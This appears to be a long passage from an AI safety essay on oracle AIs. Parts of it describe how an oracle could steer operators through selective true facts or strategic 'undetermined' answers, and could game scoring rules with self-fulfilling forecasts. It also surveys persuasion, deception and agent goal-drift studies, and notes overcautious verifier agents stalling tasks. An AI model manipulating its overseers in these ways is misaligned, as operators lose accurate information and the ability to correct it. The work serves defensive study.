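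McKelvey's theorem concerns committees, so applying it to oracles is only an analogy. An operator who decides alone and has a fixed ranking can't be led around a cycle, because if she prefers a to x, b to a and y to b, she must prefer y to x. An operator is more vulnerable if she judges plans on cost, speed and safety and accepts any change that improves two of the three. The three columns of votes could then represent her three criteria, and she could end up choosing y without any colleagues. The oracle also needs some control over the agenda. It has that control if people ask "what could we do instead?", but much less if they bring their own list of options.

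### Steering by "undetermined"

An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" has little room to select facts or word them persuasively. But in their 2012 paper on oracle AI, Armstrong and his colleagues warn that such an oracle could push development in a chosen direction by answering "undetermined" to many questions.

Suppose a research agency asks whether each of six vaccine designs would work. All six would, but the oracle answers "yes" for one and "undetermined" for the others. The agency sensibly funds the design it knows will work. Ten years later, the factories make that design, the staff are trained in it, and most new questions are about it. A reviewer would struggle to object to any of the five "undetermined" answers, because they would need separate evidence that the oracle could have worked out the answer.

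The oracle's five answers are lies if "undetermined" means that it can't work out the answer, but they are true if the word means only that it is giving no answer. Designers could insist on the stricter meaning, but they would have just as much trouble checking that the oracle kept to it.

The agency might instead try to infer something from the silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that wants to help a defender and can prove publicly that the defender is strong. It does so whenever it can, because the proof deters the attacker. When the AI is silent, the attacker therefore takes this as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than if the AI had never existed.

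The agency could use the same reasoning to expose an oracle that favours one vaccine design, but only if the oracle is seldom ignorant. Suppose a rival design has a 50% chance of working, and the oracle hides good news about it but reports bad news. If 10% of the time the oracle can't tell whether the rival works, an answer of "undetermined" should raise the agency's estimate from 50% to 91%. If 80% of the time it can't tell, the estimate should rise only to 56%. The agency can't work out how far to raise its estimate without knowing how often the oracle is ignorant and which design it favours.

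An AI can change who wins a contest by choosing when to stay silent, even if everyone knows the rule it follows. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender and an attacker play a game with four equally likely situations. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins in two of them and the attacker wins in the other two. If it speaks only when the defender can benefit, the defender wins in those two situations and still has an even chance in the others, so the defender wins 75% of the time. The AI says nothing false, and both players understand what its silence means. It could favour the attacker in the same way by speaking only when the attacker can benefit.

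### What separates steering from good advice?

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer is persuading in this sense, and so is the oracle that spent weeks criticising the oxygen supplier. Every useful adviser changes what people believe and leaves most facts out. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, so whether the examples above qualify depends on which account one accepts.

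If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning, as a subliminal advertisement might, then the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge, because the judge reasons perfectly throughout. This definition fits flattery and threats well, but under it most steering by true answers wouldn't count as manipulation, because the operator draws her own conclusions from what she reads.

Another view is that influence counts as manipulation only if it is hidden. One test is to tell the person how the adviser chose the information and see whether the influence survives. The oxygen operator's estimate would drop from 67% back towards 5% if she learned that the oracle had picked twenty facts out of two hundred. The judge already knows everything about the prosecutor's method and still convicts. On this view, the oracle manipulated the operator, while the prosecutor only used an advantage over the judge.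 That may be right if the judge can demand a better investigation, but it is less convincing if she has no other source of information, like an operator with only one oracle.

We could instead compare the person's decision with the one she would make if she knew everything the adviser knows. By this standard the prosecutor does steer the judge, who would convict half as many people with full information. But the standard misses the case of the three reviewers, who already knew all they needed about the four plans and still ended up with one that nobody wanted. The standard is also hard to apply to an oracle that knows far more than anyone could read.

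Asking only whether the advice leaves people better off by their own standards may seem simpler, but it arguably misses some manipulation. It would catch the reviewers' case, because they clearly end up worse off. But suppose a nervous patient needs an operation, and an oracle tells him only the reassuring facts about it. He agrees and recovers. Many people would say the oracle still manipulated him, because the decision was his to make and he made it without hearing about the risks.

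It is more useful for reviewers to ask why an oracle gave one answer instead of another. A good adviser mentions a fact because it matters to the decision, and would have mentioned an equally important fact on the other side. The oracle in the oxygen example would not have done so, and the one in the vaccine example said "yes" only about the design it favoured. Reviewers can apply this test without settling whether the oracle has intentions, since even a news feed can fail it by accident. Some one-sided advice is honest, though. A safety inspector reports only faults, which misleads nobody as long as the reader knows that this is the inspector's job.

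Precautions against misuse raise the same difficulty. Mattsson and colleagues consider making an AI's advice deliberately imperfect so that attackers can't exploit it, but note that going too far could itself count as manipulating users. An operator who receives a deliberately weakened answer may never realize that she should look elsewhere, as she could after an open refusal.

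## How far does advice over many turns move people?

The oxygen supplier example assumed that the operator followed Bayes' rule. Experiments have measured how much a single message or conversation sways real people. Researchers know much less about the effect of consulting the same system for weeks, which is how an operator would use an oracle.

### One message and one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 76,977 adults in the UK agreed with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The researchers had instructed each model to argue for a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply.

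Reading a 200-word argument written by a model moved participants about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with the same model moved people about 10 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on back-and-forth. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

One of their tests is especially relevant to an oracle that can choose among acceptable answers. At each turn, a model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This increased the effect by 2.3 points for open-source models and by about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Choosing one of twelve replies takes less than four bits of information, so a little freedom at each turn made a measurable difference. Fact-checking might remove some of that difference, because the methods that made models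 more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in a later series of experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Policy conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

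| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to a debater's length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

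Limiting an oracle to short answers would therefore weaken its influence without removing it. Replies of about 55 words still moved people roughly ten points. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" could convey much less in each answer, but none of these experiments tested one.

The findings also seem to extend to speech. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of about 600 people, every version of an AI that held spoken conversations with participants shifted their opinions compared with a control group.

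These conversations also affect what people do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that one conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so what an operator says she believes after a conversation may be a poor predictor of what she will do.

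Most of the effect eventually fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders or the effect on donations.

### Would repeated conversations add up?

The 2026 experiments leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain these effects or increase them. A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends heavily on how often people talk to the AI. Suppose that each conversation moves an operator ten points towards some conclusion, and that 40% of her total shift survives each month. If she has one conversation a month, her shift just after each one levels off at

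10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If she has one every week and forgets at the same rate, about 80% survives from one conversation to the next. The limit is then

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points.

These limits are probably too high, because a second conversation about the same question is likely to have less effect than the first. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked whether people changed their position at each turn of a long discussion with a language model. Changes became rarer as the discussion went on, and from turn 21 people mostly kept their position. But an operator asks many different questions, and someone who has stopped changing her mind about one supplier could still be persuaded about the next.

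The calculation also overstates how quickly people forget. If 40% of the shift survived each month, about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, but the 2026 experiments found that about a seventh remained after a typical delay of ten months. The comparison is rough because the 2025 experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the shift lasts.

### Weeks of use

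Several trials have followed people for longer, but most studied attachment or wellbeing rather than persuasion. The largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and returned a month later. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make some versions friendlier and others more distant.

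In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, however, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. An operator might therefore become more attached to an oracle while enjoying it less.

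The trial also measured reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the friendly versions. The topic made more difference. People who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher than those who discussed politics in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. The political conversations are closer to an operator's work, so reliance in the personal conversations may be higher than an operator's reliance on an oracle would be.

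In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had summaries of the participant's earlier conversations or questionnaire answers. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed to people more than this personal information did. Every group talked to an AI, so some of the change over the five days could have come from answering the same survey repeatedly. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Wiping an oracle's memory after each answer might therefore do little to stop an operator from growing used to it, because she would still remember the earlier answers.

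A third trial comes closer to measuring repeated persuasion. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. Each session lasted ten turns, and afterwards participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the dataset but doesn't estimate how far opinions moved. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all the sessions and passed the quality checks, and they may have been unusually interested in chatbots.

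Other long trials bear less directly on how far advice moves people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured emotional dependence and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app that people used about three and a half days a week. These trials show that researchers can keep people using a chatbot for weeks under controlled conditions, as a trial of repeated persuasion would require.

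Akbulut and colleagues describe a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. They also cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI justified badly. Checking an oracle's reasons would therefore help protect an operator if the oracle argued poorly.

### Deceptive advisers at the chessboard

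Chess is a convenient way to study an adviser who is trying to make someone fail, because the game has a clear winner and a computer can check every move afterwards. Most persuasion experiments don't include such an adviser. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess oracle, one that wants the player to win and one that wants them to lose. Both would be much stronger than the player, who would know the chance of getting each kind but not which one was giving the advice.

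The player could choose a move first, then hear the oracle's suggestion and decide whether to switch, which would show whether the advice had any influence. The researchers would look for how low the chance that the oracle is friendly must fall before the player does better to ignore it altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the oracle approach than one of 20%.

The proposal also explains why deception is difficult even for a brilliant adviser. The hostile oracle has to suggest good moves to keep the player's trust, but these might leave the player strong enough to win without further help. A friendly oracle has trouble too, since its best moves may look strange to a weaker player. Miller and colleagues did not run any games.

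Members of LessWrong later tried a similar experiment with human advisers. In *Deception Chess*, a player played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The organiser managed to hold only two games.

The player in the first game was rated roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers around 1500 to 1600. He won, but his first serious mistake was a move a deceptive adviser suggested, and he later turned down a good sacrifice from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious. At the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

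That deceiver had planned to give almost entirely honest advice and betray him late in the game, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. The deceiver once invented a danger to talk him out of what seemed to be the best move, but the danger turned out to be real, and the lie saved him from a serious mistake.

The second player was new to chess and had much stronger advisers. Short of time, he took a rook on a deceiver's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible mistake. He lost his queen on the next move and then the game. Yet he had been sure that that deceiver was lying, and he identified the other one once the organiser told him there were two. The player who won had trusted the wrong person. Spotting a dishonest adviser is evidently a different skill from making good decisions while that adviser is talking.

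One win and one loss are too few to estimate how often such deception works. If players lost at some fixed rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1% to 99%. The first player's account of his method is more informative. He found it much easier to judge moves that others suggested, as a reviewer must, than to think of good ones himself, but he doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill.

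### Small requests before large ones

An oracle might also lead an operator through a series of recommendations, each only slightly more demanding than the last. Psychologists call a two-step version of this the foot-in-the-door technique. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one, even when a different person made the second request. The effect therefore can't depend entirely on the relationship with whoever is asking, so a fresh copy of an oracle could still benefit from what an earlier copy had persuaded the operator to do.

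The average effect is modest. A 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between making a small first request and getting agreement to a larger one was 0.17. If half of all participants agreed to the larger request, that would mean about 58% agreed after a small first request and about 42% agreed without one. The technique worked only for prosocial requests, but planning for a hospital's patients might well count as prosocial. The time between the requests made no difference.

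Burger (1999) argues in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several psychological processes operate at the same time. Someone who agrees to a small request may start to see themselves as helpful or want to act consistently, but may also resent the pressure and resist.

A related technique is the low-ball, in which someone agrees to a proposal and then learns that it will cost more. Burger and Caputo (2015) reviewed the published experiments and found that the technique reliably increases compliance. It seems to work best when people have agreed in public and the extra cost is small. The operator at the health office would be in this position if she announced a winter plan to every hospital in the region and the oracle then mentioned one more modest expense.

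These findings apply to an oracle only indirectly, because an oracle makes no requests unless the operator asks it what to do. The experiments also usually stop after two steps, so their averages don't show whether the effect would keep growing over twenty steps.

### Trained operators and a far more capable adviser

None of these studies combined trained operators, a reviewer who checks every answer, and an adviser far more capable than either. The persuasion experiments used survey volunteers and sent them the AI's replies without review. The advisers in the chess games were amateurs. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that researchers have acknowledged this threat but "not yet systematically studied" it.

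An operator might move further than the volunteers did. Many of the volunteers already had opinions about the policies they discussed, but an operator usually asks a question because she doesn't know the answer. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The volunteers also had no history with their persuader, while an operator may have seen the oracle's forecasts come true for months.

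Forgetting may not protect her either. If she cancels the oxygen contract the afternoon she reads the answer, it makes little difference that her opinion would have drifted back by summer, and her next questions will be about the new supplier.

It is unclear how much more persuasive a more capable AI would be. In the 2025 experiments, persuasion increased by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. That suggests gradual growth, but the models were all ordinary chatbots, so the trend is weak evidence about a system that understands a subject much better than any person.

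There are also good reasons to expect smaller effects. A volunteer loses nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about government policy, whereas an operator bears the consequences of her decisions and will see many of the results, as when she compares January's admissions with the forecast. She would also know that the oracle might be trying to steer her. The winning chess player knew that two of his advisers wanted him to lose, and he avoided risky positions even when most of his advisers recommended one.

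A reviewer could remove false claims and shorten the answers, which would take away much of what made the AI so persuasive. This would work best against an oracle that relied on volume or inaccurate claims, and much less well against one that steered by selecting true facts. The published figures may therefore overstate how far one reviewed answer would move a trained operator, but they don't set an upper limit on the effect of a series of answers that she acts on as she goes.

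Chess experiments could help close part of this gap cheaply. Free chess programs are far stronger than any human, so researchers could already use one as a hostile adviser to experienced players. They could add a reviewer who approves or rejects each suggested move, and run enough games over several weeks to see whether players get better at resisting the adviser or come to trust it more.

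## Why would an oracle pursue an aim across many answers?

The AI models in the persuasion experiments argued for a position because researchers told them to, and the deceptive chess advisers had the job of making the player lose. Nobody gives an oracle such an instruction, so if it deliberately steers an operator over several weeks, the aim must come from somewhere else, such as the way designers score its answers or the text it learned from.

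For a reviewer's purposes, an oracle pursues an aim across answers if its answer to today's question depends on how that answer will affect later ones. An oracle can meet this definition whether or not it has desires.

### A score that covers many questions

Designers could create such an aim by rewarding an oracle for its total accuracy. As Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an online post, total accuracy is highest when the oracle gets a rapid stream of easy questions. Suppose the health office's oracle can answer today's question in two ways and scores between 0 and 1 on each question:

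| | Score today | Score on each of the next ten questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Answer that leads to easier questions | 0.7 | 0.9 | 9.7 |

An oracle that maximises only today's score gives its most accurate answer, but if it maximises its total score, it will give a less accurate answer whenever that raises later scores by more than it loses today. If the designers instead penalise total error, the oracle does best when the operator stops asking questions, because each new answer can only add error. More computing power would also improve later scores, so the oracle could gain by recommending that the operator buy some.

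A score on one forecast can have a similar effect if the oracle can still influence the outcome. Suppose it predicts 4,200 influenza admissions for January. If it aims to be proved right at the end of January, it could advise the hospitals in December to admit milder cases.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for incentives of this kind in systems that make a single decision. The designer draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, and deletes arrows for information that doesn't help the decision. The system can gain from controlling something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the score. Scoring each answer separately removes the path that runs through the next question. But another path may remain, because an answer can change the world, and the world determines whether the answer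 was right.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the forecast. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

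A forecast p is honest if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Announcing any one of these forecasts makes it correct.

A common way to reward accuracy is the quadratic score. It takes twice the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. When forecasts can't affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. In the bank example, the scores are:

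| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which slightly overstates the risk and almost guarantees a run.

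Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. For each rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

A forecast can also make itself false. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh, after which its inhabitants repented and the city was saved. Suppose they would repent only if the forecast probability of destruction were above 50%, and the city would certainly fall otherwise. The forecast with the best quadratic score is then exactly 50%, and the city falls. An oracle that maximises its accuracy may therefore have a reason not to give a useful warning.

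In the bank and Nineveh examples, the forecaster considers only the current question. Influencing one outcome doesn't require an aim that spans several answers.

### What training for accuracy leaves open

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions would start making self-fulfilling ones. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell suggested that the machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as the machine itself. The machine would then have no reason to exploit its influence.

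However, this wouldn't fully prevent self-fulfilling predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* explains that the machine might simulate the Predict-O-Matic to work out what it will predict. If the simulated machine simulates another one, and so on, each layer can bring the prediction closer to a self-fulfilling one.

Rubi and Johannes argue that accuracy in training can't determine which behaviour an oracle learns. Suppose it trains on records of past events that it couldn't have influenced. It might learn to predict what will happen after people read its forecast, or what would happen if nobody read it. It might also learn to maximise its total accuracy. These policies give the same answers in training and differ only once people act on the answers.

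For example, suppose announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, while announcing 30% would make it 30%. An oracle that maximises its score would choose 80%, because more predictable outcomes score higher. An oracle that simply reports its estimates would have no preference. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect simple reporting, because maximising a score takes extra calculation that brings no benefit in training.

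They also think an oracle would probably learn to consider only the current question, but training doesn't push it to do so, and they knew of no way to confirm that it had. Even an oracle that considers only the current question might coordinate its answers if it treats its current choice as evidence of how it chooses at other times. It might give up some accuracy now to help its other answers, because an oracle that does so has probably also shaped those answers to help this one. Very simple learning systems have shown a similar pattern.

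### Learners that changed their own future inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning systems change their own future inputs to improve their performance. They call an incentive to do this hidden if it doesn't affect the learner's behaviour, and they investigated which training methods reveal it.

In one test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

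| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earned half a point more immediately but lost a full point on the next move. The researchers wanted a learner that maximised only its current reward, so defecting was the desired behaviour in this test. In another test, a learner predicted two numbers and could make one easier to predict next time by deliberately predicting the other badly.

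Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed, even though each learner's own training still counted only the current reward. Selection favoured learners that had made their own later steps easier.

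Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience, also failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. It failed without any selection between learners, but only from a specially chosen starting point. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to get better rewards when it cooperates.

The researchers tried to fix these failures with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that makes the next step easier passes the benefit to another learner. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

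Context swapping had little effect on users' changing interests in a more realistic simulation of news recommendations. Each recommended article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations became more likely to return, so the audience would change under any training method. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping may have failed to prevent it because the copies of the audience grew so different that a strategy suited to one no longer suited another.

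These learners were tiny, and the prisoner's dilemma player had only one adjustable number, so the results don't show how often a large model would behave this way. But they do show a risk even when engineers train an oracle on one answer at a time. If the engineers deploy several versions and keep whichever scores best after a few months, they could reward long-term influence even though their training didn't. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for Scientist AI by requiring engineers to choose between versions using only a fixed dataset.

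### Goals over long tasks

An oracle might also acquire an aim that no designer rewarded. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained to imitate human writing could plausibly learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats unintended goals as a separate problem from the one Krueger and colleagues studied. A system may learn a goal that fits its training data but leads to different behaviour in new situations.

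Recent evidence on how well models keep to a goal over many steps comes from tool-using agents, not oracles. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated hedge fund. Their instructions were to maximise profit, but messages during the task urged them to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models, most of them from 2025, kept to it almost perfectly.

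The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted from its goal. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, the researchers reversed an agent's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version that reasoned before acting usually switched. The agents that failed apparently kept following the old goal because it was still present in their own earlier messages.

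Researchers supplied both goals, so the experiments don't show that models invent aims of their own. They suggest that an oracle that can read its record could continue a pattern from earlier answers, even if an older model wrote them. The effect may depend heavily on the task, since Menon and colleagues got different results when they simulated an emergency room.

A step in a task can also become an unintended goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks other agents' answers. If it becomes too focused on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt, it can hold up the whole task. An oracle trained to avoid mistakes might similarly answer "undetermined" too often, even without a long-term plan.

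### A lean without an aim

The effects of a constant tendency, such as pleasing the person who asks, can also accumulate over many answers. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learns from short, friendly customer service conversations to sound agreeable. It may then put politeness ahead of accuracy when someone asks for medical or legal advice.

Suppose the operator hopes to close a ward and asks every week how many beds the hospitals will need. The correct answer is always 1,000. Each week the oracle starts from its previous figure and lowers it by 3%, because a lower number pleases her. After 20 weeks the figure is

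1,000 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 544.

Random errors of about 3% in either direction would mostly cancel out, typically leaving the figure within about 13% of the truth. The oracle's errors are all in the same direction, but a reviewer who compares each answer only with the previous one sees small revisions.

Retraining can strengthen a lean that starts out very small. Suppose an oracle predicts which of two equally good suppliers each hospital will use. Hospitals follow every prediction of supplier B, but ignore 1% of predictions of supplier A and use B instead. Engineers regularly retrain the oracle to predict each supplier as often as hospitals have recently used it. Each round multiplies A's share by 0.99, so the share halves after 69 rounds and eventually almost disappears. The oracle never tries to favour B, and its predictions become more accurate as A loses customers.

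*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how, under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on outcomes that its previous version influenced leads to a stable point. As the supplier example shows, that point may not be a good one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives for influence broadly enough to include accidental side effects, because optimising for some objectives changes people even when that isn't the system's aim.

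### Why would a question-answerer want anything?

A sceptic may doubt that training a system to answer questions would give it any aim. One commenter on the post by Rubi and Johannes thought it obvious that oracles would consider only the current question by default, and pictured a system that takes a plan and predicts its outcome.

Bengio and colleagues make a more precise version of this case. A system can predict what a manipulator would do without being one, just as a historian can explain a war without starting one. Because their training method never rewards coordinated errors across many answers, they also argue that it is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their bound is

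P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For instance, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't measure either one for a real system.

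Critics can reply that developers train today's chatbots partly on human approval, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Another commenter on the same post warned that such training can easily make a system look beyond the current question. Even for Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that unexpected goal-directed behaviour might arise in several subtle ways. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden optimiser inside the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, but they argue that to cause serious harm, it would have to make a pattern of errors that training penalises.

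The sceptic's case is strongest for a predictor that learns from fixed historical data and whose developers never select versions by how they perform in use. It is weaker for a chatbot that developers train on approval and revise after every release. An organisation that wants an oracle soon would probably start from such a chatbot.

### Defences that matter even without an aim

If the sceptic is right, operators have less need for episodic reward and resets, which are meant to stop an oracle from planning ahead. Neither would necessarily remove a lean, such as a tendency to give agreeable answers. An agreeable answer earns approval immediately, so episodic reward can encourage it just as much, and a reset doesn't make the oracle less agreeable. A reset would still help in the ward example if it stopped the oracle from building on its previous figure.

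Sequence review would still be useful because a reviewer who compared the first and twentieth estimates would see that the forecast had fallen by almost half. The review could also catch dangerous plans that operators assemble deliberately or by accident. Engineers would still need to track which outcomes the oracle had influenced before using them for retraining. To test for agreeableness, the office could have a second operator ask the same question but say she hopes to keep the ward open. If the oracle gave her a higher number, at least one of the two answers would be wrong.

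## Can the oracle be built so that it has no such aim?

The most direct way to stop an oracle from planning across answers is to make sure it gains nothing by doing so. Episodic reward is meant to ensure this by rewarding the oracle only for its current answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial for their low-bandwidth oracle.

In one of their examples, the oracle picks which of n companies' shares will do best over the next week. A week later, the operators give it a score of

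(n − r) / (n − 1),

where r is the company's actual rank. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the score.

If an oracle is asked which company's shares will rise next week, investors may act on its answer, so the oracle could gain by naming a company whose shares will rise because it was named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. "Which town will get the most rain next week?" meets this standard, but a question about share prices often doesn't.

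### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that isolates each episode from the outside world. The system, BoMAI (short for boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room. The operator sits inside, reads its messages and types in its rewards. If she presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. All the rewards for that episode are therefore final before she can act on an answer outside the room.

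BoMAI still has to learn where its rewards come from, and its experience would be the same whether the reward was the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If BoMAI believed it was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number.

Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI less likely to settle on the memory theory by penalising theories that need a lot of working memory during an episode. They multiply the initial weight of a theory that needs ℓ memory cells by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take more cells than treating it as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles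 on harmless theories approaches 1.

The proof assumes that harmful theories need more memory. It also applies only in the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the same result but has only informal arguments about what happens earlier. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could build it as described.

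Even if someone could build BoMAI, an episode can contain many messages, and it would plan all of them together to earn a high rating. Its answers would have to convince the operator, but they could contain errors the operator couldn't detect. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators who discover a mistake can come back and ask better questions. That is less reassuring if the operators discover the mistake only after acting on the answer, for example by building a chemical plant.

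### Plans that the overseer understands

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more practical kind of short-sighted training. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, teaches it to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

at each step. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens, so the system can learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

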